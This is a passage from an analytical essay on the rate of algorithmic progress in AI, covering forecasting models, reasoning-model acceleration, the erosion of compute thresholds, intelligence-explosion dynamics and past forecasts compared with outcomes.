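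One way to sharpen the dispute is to ask whether today's chips or today's papers would have helped researchers more in 2008. The chips would have let them run larger experiments, but they would still have had to devise the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. The papers would have been useful immediately. A good graphics chip of 2008 could perform at most about 10¹² operations a second. At 30% of that speed, a hundred of them could have completed the 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of Karpathy's $73 run in about 17 days and matched GPT-2 eleven years early. This assumes that the researchers also had the modern training text and could work around the chips' small memories and slow connections.

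By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have occupied a million of those chips for a year, so the insights would have been of little use for today's largest models without the hardware that came later. Yudkowsky's side does have the better case for a model like GPT-2.

### How near the ceiling people get

Paul Christiano holds a third view, that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best performance their data and hardware allow. In a 2018 statement quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he imagines giving graduate students from 1990 a big budget and all the technology of 2017 except the AI. He thought it plausible that "20 good grad students" could nearly match the best 2017 results in supervised learning and reinforcement learning within three years. The opposing view is that there are a great many improvements, which take thousands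 of person-years to find and together are worth orders of magnitude.

Byrnes thinks the history of language models mostly supports Christiano's view but, unlike Christiano, makes an exception for paradigm changes. One of Byrnes's examples is that researchers found the error in Kaplan's rule for dividing compute soon after the error began to matter.

The LSTM may be another example. Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the modern Transformer meet at around 10¹³ FLOP, and beyond that point the Transformer's efficiency advantage grows roughly as the 0.39 power of compute. A PC from 2000 that performed a billion operations a second would have completed about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP in a day. If the curves hold at that scale, a modern Transformer would have been only about 2.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. In that case, researchers using LSTMs in 2000 were not far below the best performance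 possible on their machines, even though LSTMs fall far short of what is possible on today's.

The chess and SAT results are less favourable to Christiano. Stockfish on a mid-1990s PC would have been far stronger than Rebel 6, and Glucose easily beat the old SAT solvers on a 1999 machine, so programmers had left much performance unused. Christiano could answer that only small groups worked on these programs, without the large budget he imagines, and that his claim concerned machine learning. The ResNet results are harder to answer this way, because ResNets were among the most widely used networks in the field and researchers were still finding large improvements to their training six years after the design appeared.

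The nanoGPT speedrun shows in more detail how progress changes as it approaches a ceiling. A commenter under Byrnes's post fitted training time against the number of records set so far and found a break at around the twelfth record. Each doubling of the number of records cut the time by about 43% before the break and about 31% after it. Returns diminished, as Christiano would expect, but competitors kept finding improvements.

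Then Brunborg's record cut the time nearly sixfold. Almost a hundred earlier records had cut the time by an average of about 4% each, so this one was equal to more than 40 ordinary records. By the trend test, it was about a year ahead of the contest's average pace. It depended on tables of word sequences, one of the oldest methods in language modelling, and on processors that had been mostly idle, so the limit competitors had been approaching applied only to one way of using the machine.

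### Reasoning models and the pace since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this advance was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which makes it one of Amodei's rare large gains. It equals about two years of progress if the usual rate is threefold a year, but only one year if the rate is tenfold, Ho's later best guess for overall progress.

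The pace also seems to have increased. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. The first step was also large, as the full o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini, released three months earlier, though o1-mini was the smaller model and the scores are uncertain by a few points.

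To check whether the acceleration was real, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability, including straight lines and curves that steepen, and compared how well each predicted results not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models, in three of the four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. These measures reflect both algorithms and compute, so they don't show how much of the acceleration came from algorithms.

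Progress at Anthropic may have accelerated further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After a year, that puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its old trend. The earlier period already included the first year of reasoning models.

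Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's test for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation as a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met this test. That is a reasonable reading of the central estimate, but the lower end of the interval falls short of a doubling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential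 RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's further conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic isn't yet near the kind of ceiling Christiano described.

By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

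Yet in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that the lab launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. It also reports that about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

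The two statements can both be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, help from AI may be keeping the index rising at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu did not quantify the effect, and a faster release schedule doesn't necessarily mean that capability is growing faster. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. If compute is growing faster than before, algorithmic progress could be slowing even while the index rises steadily.

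## Using a rate to forecast AI progress

A forecast of AI capability has to combine the growth of compute with the progress of algorithms. The usual procedure starts with a yearly growth factor for training compute, c, and a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, a. Effective compute then grows by a factor of c × a each year:

effective compute after t years = effective compute today × (c × a)^t

The forecaster also needs a way to predict capability from effective compute. This can be a fitted line that relates effective compute to a benchmark score, or a guess at how much effective compute a particular ability requires.

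### Three five-year projections

If training compute keeps growing 4-fold a year, it will grow about 1,000-fold in five years. The table combines this growth with three rates of algorithmic progress, all within the range of published estimates.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Growth over five years | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 33,000 | 6.6 years |
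| 3 | 12 | 250,000 | 5.6 years |
| 10 | 40 | 100 million | 3.7 years |

After five years, the fastest projection gives about 3,000 times as much effective compute as the slowest. But the dates in the last column are only three years apart, because the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the yearly factor.

The same formula can be used to check a rate against past progress. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of 10 times a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. Although 10 is his own best guess, he finds it hard to explain so large a gain by the differences in the models' designs, and suggests that better data and scale-dependent improvements may explain the rest.

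Widely different estimates of effective compute growth can give similar forecasts of capability if each is paired with an exponent fitted to the same past trend. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. If effective compute grew 8-fold a year over that period, the horizon grew as effective compute to the power 0.57. If it grew 12-fold or 40-fold, the exponent was 0.48 or 0.32. Projected forward five years with its own exponent, each rate gives a horizon 380 times as long. A forecaster who combined the 0.48 exponent from one study with the 40-fold rate from another would predict a horizon about 18 times too long.

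The choice of rate therefore matters most when the target is not based on the recent trend, or when compute no longer grows as it did before.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. Cotra used biology to make several guesses at the compute required. One was based on the human brain. Another, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, was an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. The guesses were for training with 2020 algorithms, so the forecast date depended directly on how fast algorithms would improve.

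Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's reasoning. She started from a 16-month halving time for image recognition, a 13-month halving time for mixed-integer programming, and Paul Christiano's reading of Grace's 2013 review, which gave 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark, but nobody had yet trained a transformative model to test improvements on, and such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She chose about 30% a year, a halving time of 32 months, and wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

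The post compares the forecast with Epoch AI's figures for what happened afterwards. The table's assumed growth in training compute follows from the other two numbers in its column.

| Yearly growth factor | Assumed | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Training compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. The post describes the gap as roughly twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth, closing it takes 22 years with the assumed factors, 13 years with only the algorithmic rate corrected, and 12 years with both corrected. Cotra's actual calculation was more detailed and had a median around 2050. Tom Davidson extended it in 2023 to include AI's own contribution to research. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, which then predicted that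 artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in every area, would arrive in 2030.

The comparison treats 3.0 as the true rate, although the interval around that estimate runs from 1.5 to 64. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, made the more basic criticism that Cotra's model used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress when it should have used ranges that change over time. A range wide enough to include threefold progress would have given much more weight to early dates.

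### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The timelines model behind it put the median arrival of a "superhuman coder" in 2027 or 2028. The group's revised model, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), moved the median to 2032. Most of the delay came from a better account of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less came from new evidence about AI progress.

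The revised model calculates algorithmic progress from its causes, so it doesn't need to assume a constant yearly rate. Researchers, AI coders and compute for experiments produce software improvements, which become harder to find over time. Multiplying the resulting efficiency by training compute gives effective compute. Extrapolating METR's time horizon then gives the amount of effective compute at which an AI could replace a company's whole coding staff.

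In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set that amount, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three gave similar dates. It also made two changes to how the model handles algorithmic progress:

- A new algorithm now takes effect only after the company has trained a model with it. This makes the projected takeoff, the rapid improvement after AI automates research, somewhat slower.
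- The model no longer calibrates today's progress as if people alone had produced it. That shortcut had made effective compute appear to grow too slowly in recent years, so each unit of it seemed to bring too much capability and the forecast dates came out too early.

Uncertainty about algorithms remains large even in much simpler models. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of its two key uncertainties. It projects that software will be 1,000 to 100 million times as efficient by 2035, which means efficiency multiplying by 2.2 to 7.7 each year for nine years.

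### Ten times a year in *From AGI to ASI*

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, use the basic procedure to consider how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper computing, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 and call conservative. At that rate, effective compute grows 10 billion times as large in a decade. Rounding down reduces the ten-year total by a factor of more than three, and replacing the 3 with the sixfold rate they also cite would raise it about a thousandfold.

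They also consider what happens if investment stops growing. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed task by at least a factor of 4 each year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This forecast uses a separate estimate of how quickly models have become cheaper to run, which also happens to be about threefold a year. The training rate can't replace it, because a method can make training cheaper without making the finished model cheaper to use.

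Genewein and colleagues attribute algorithmic progress mostly to many small improvements. If a few scale-dependent changes produced most of it instead, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the threefold gain would depend partly on growing investment, and a forecaster could not assume the same gain if investment stopped growing.

### How quickly a compute threshold erodes

Governments that want to restrain AI could ban training runs above a certain size. *The Closing Window* considers such a ban, along with monitoring of large clusters of chips. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The table assumes an ability takes exactly 10²⁴ FLOP when the ban begins, and shows how much compute it takes later at different rates of algorithmic progress.

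| Years after the ban | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 2 × 10²² |
| 3 | 4 × 10²² | 10²¹ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁵ |

Governments would have to monitor smaller clusters as well as lower the limit to match. A single consumer graphics card that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second could perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If its limited memory is ignored, that would be enough to reproduce the ability after a little over five years of progress at the 3-fold rate, or 17 months at the 60-fold rate. *The Closing Window* gives the single consumer card as an example of the point where control through compute probably becomes infeasible.

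The 60-fold rate is a reasonable warning for the first year or two of a ban but a poor basis for a longer plan. Extended to five years, it implies that a small laboratory experiment would be enough, which is absurd. The rate comes from models catching up with a stronger leader, often by using its outputs, and a ban would stop anyone from training new leaders above the limit.

Scale-dependent improvements would make a limit on training compute last longer. Forethought estimates algorithmic progress at only 1.9 times a year for runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If future progress is similar, governments have less reason to restrict AI research in addition to training. Scale dependence also counts against plans that would let training runs grow while holding algorithms back. *AI 2040*, a later proposal from the AI Futures Project, has runs growing from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 with slower algorithmic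 progress. Forethought points out that at that scale, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would notice. Other scale-dependent methods would become just as easy to notice.

### If compute stops growing

Suppose that compute has grown 4-fold a year and measured algorithmic efficiency has grown 3-fold a year, and then the growth of compute slows or stops. Whether efficiency keeps growing at the same rate depends on what caused the earlier gains. If researchers find improvements at a steady pace whatever the size of the training runs, efficiency keeps tripling every year. But the whole measured gain may have come from running the same algorithms at larger scale. In that case, efficiency must grow as C^0.79, where C is compute, to triple with each 4-fold increase in compute, and its growth slows or stops when the growth of compute does.

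| Yearly growth of compute | Five-year growth of effective compute, if algorithms improve with time | The same, if gains come only with scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 7,800 | 500 |
| None | 243 | 1 |

The two explanations fit the past equally well and give the same forecast while compute keeps growing, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 243 if compute stops growing. In the time-driven case, the assumed rate of algorithmic progress then matters again. On a logarithmic scale, progress would continue at 33% of its old pace if algorithms had been improving 2-fold a year, 44% if 3-fold, and 62% if 10-fold.

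The truth is probably somewhere between the scale-only and time-driven columns. Capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. That rules out the extreme version of the scale-only case. But the time-driven column is right only if research doesn't need growing amounts of compute either.

The writer Gwern rejects that assumption. In an online discussion of Erdil and Besiroglu's results, he argued that algorithmic progress depends on compute because researchers make discoveries by running many experiments. He therefore expects algorithms to stagnate if compute does. He added that early versions of some important ideas, such as shortcuts between a network's layers, existed decades before anyone had the computers to show that they worked. The person he was answering replied that most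 such experiments are small, so a ban on only the largest training runs would not affect them.

In 2025 Peter Barnett, who later wrote *The Closing Window*, tested this reply by cataloguing 36 innovations used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating the compute used to develop each one. About half could still have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. For the innovations that took substantial resources, the amount required doubled each year.

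A few innovations matter far more than the rest, so counting them doesn't show how much of the gain would have survived. The largest probably would have, since the smaller Transformer of 2017 took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, compared with roughly 10²¹ for GPT-2. The correction to Kaplan's rule probably wouldn't have, because it relied on single runs of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Barnett's evidence supports the claim that research could continue under a limit on the size of training runs. But it isn't evidence against Gwern's point about a fixed total supply of compute, because a company running many small experiments still needs chips for all of them.

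### Time horizons under slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues make Gwern's position into a forecast. They start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find, and λ determines how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, log A soon grows λ/β times as fast as log E. If E stops growing, A still improves, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

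In this model, both terms of effective compute and the time horizon grow in proportion to a company's total research compute. If compute growth halves, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Growing from one hour to a working month of 167 hours requires 7.4 doublings, which would take 8.6 years at the slower rate instead of 4.3.

Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which compute grows at about its usual pace until around 2028 and more slowly after that. In their forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% because AI is further from meeting that standard, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

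The evidence linking the horizon to training compute is limited. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, but it levels off slightly at the top. The forecast also assumes that research is limited by compute and not by labour. An appendix adds human researchers to the equation and gets the same result if growth in their number slows along with growth in compute. That result doesn't cover a case where AI researchers are plentiful, and the paper states that its assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

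### When AI improves its own software

If AI systems do the research, better algorithms make those systems more capable or more numerous, and they then find further improvements. Whether this feedback speeds up or dies out depends on the returns to research effort, r. Each doubling of the total research to date multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by 2^r.

Suppose that the amount of research done each month is proportional to the current efficiency of algorithms, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

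| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

If hardware stays fixed, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Researchers call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion. Published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI.

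The estimates depend on the measured rate of algorithmic progress. Researchers calculate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of accumulated research. If both triple each year, r is 1. If efficiency instead grows 10-fold a year, r is log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that earlier estimates used the threefold rate, which they consider too low. Using a higher rate makes an explosion look more likely.

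Correcting for scale-dependent gains has the opposite effect and lowers r. If some past progress came from larger training runs, the calculation wrongly attributes that progress to research effort. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that if algorithmic progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, r is also half as large, and that this could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion. In the example, r would fall from 2.1 to 1.05, so the two corrections nearly cancel. Josephson reaches a similar conclusion from the claim that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop, though the small experiments behind the Transformer are evidence against that claim.

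One reply from people who still expect an explosion is that data quality may not face the same limit. AI could write better training material or build better practice tasks for reinforcement learning while the size of training runs stays fixed. Forethought expects some slowing here. So far, developers have improved data largely by extracting what human experts already know, and AI that surpasses the experts will have to create better material from scratch. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written explanations, which won't exist for new techniques. But Forethought argues that such obstacles make every step harder by about the same proportion. If each step would have been quicker than the last, progress still accelerates when every step takes 50% longer.

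That argument works only if the handicap is constant. If data became harder to improve with every step, r would fall, and a large enough fall would end the acceleration. Filtered text may also lose its advantage as training runs grow, as Mohri and colleagues found, so the benefit of better data may shrink with scale, while the Transformer's grows.

A second reply is that AI researchers could run many small experiments and extrapolate from them, as Hoffmann and colleagues did to correct Kaplan's rule. Barnett's catalogue is the best evidence for this reply. Extrapolation works less well for methods that show no benefit at small scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described the reverse problem, in which many changes look good in small tests but disappoint in large ones.

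Finally, there may be large improvements nobody has found. Ho accepts that better methods for a fixed amount of compute could exist, but suspects they are hard to find, since people have been looking. Forethought suggests that each level of compute makes a new set of methods worth discovering. If so, there might be far more left to discover in an explosion that began when training runs used 10³² FLOP than in one that began at 10²⁷, and past rates would be of little use in forecasting either.

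Ho considers a software explosion less likely than he did before studying scale dependence. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%. The evidence so far is mixed. METR estimates faster progress at Anthropic, but DeepMind's index has risen steadily.

### Past forecasts against outcomes

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

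| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

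Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the old one. He also misjudged how steady progress affects benchmark scores. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had expected the same progress to produce something closer to a rise from 10% to 12%.

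The first error was partly about algorithms, because reasoning models seem to have caused most of the faster trend. The second was about how progress translates into scores. Todd doesn't say how much of the error came from algorithms and how much from compute, and the split can't be calculated from his figures. The clearest breakdown is still the one for Cotra's report, where algorithms account for about three quarters of the error in the growth of effective compute.

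Some of the largest forecasting misses would have been hard to avoid even with the right rate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. No forecaster had a tested way to predict from effective compute when AI would produce new mathematics.

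Shorter-term forecasts have done better. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other benchmarks were fairly close. The one clear miss was a cybersecurity test, on which the median forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at about 70 to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

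### Rules for stating a rate

Many of these errors begin when a forecaster takes a rate from one setting and uses it in another. Whoever publishes a rate can prevent much of this by stating five things with it:

- The task and the level of performance, because an easy level and a hard one can give very different rates.
- The scale, in FLOP. A gain measured for a frontier budget may be far larger than the gain for a small one.
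- The reference algorithm, such as an LSTM or a dense Transformer.
- Whether the rate includes better data, and whether it counts the compute used to train any larger model that supplied the data.
- The interval, which the forecaster should carry through the whole calculation. Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year compounds over five years to between 32-fold and 300 million-fold.

Under these rules, the oldest direct measurement would be stated as follows. From 2012 to 2019, the training compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 per year, starting from a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP, with AlexNet as the reference algorithm and the same photographs throughout. Hernandez and Brown gave no uncertainty interval. Stating the rate this way shows how far the measurement is, in both task and compute, from a language model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.
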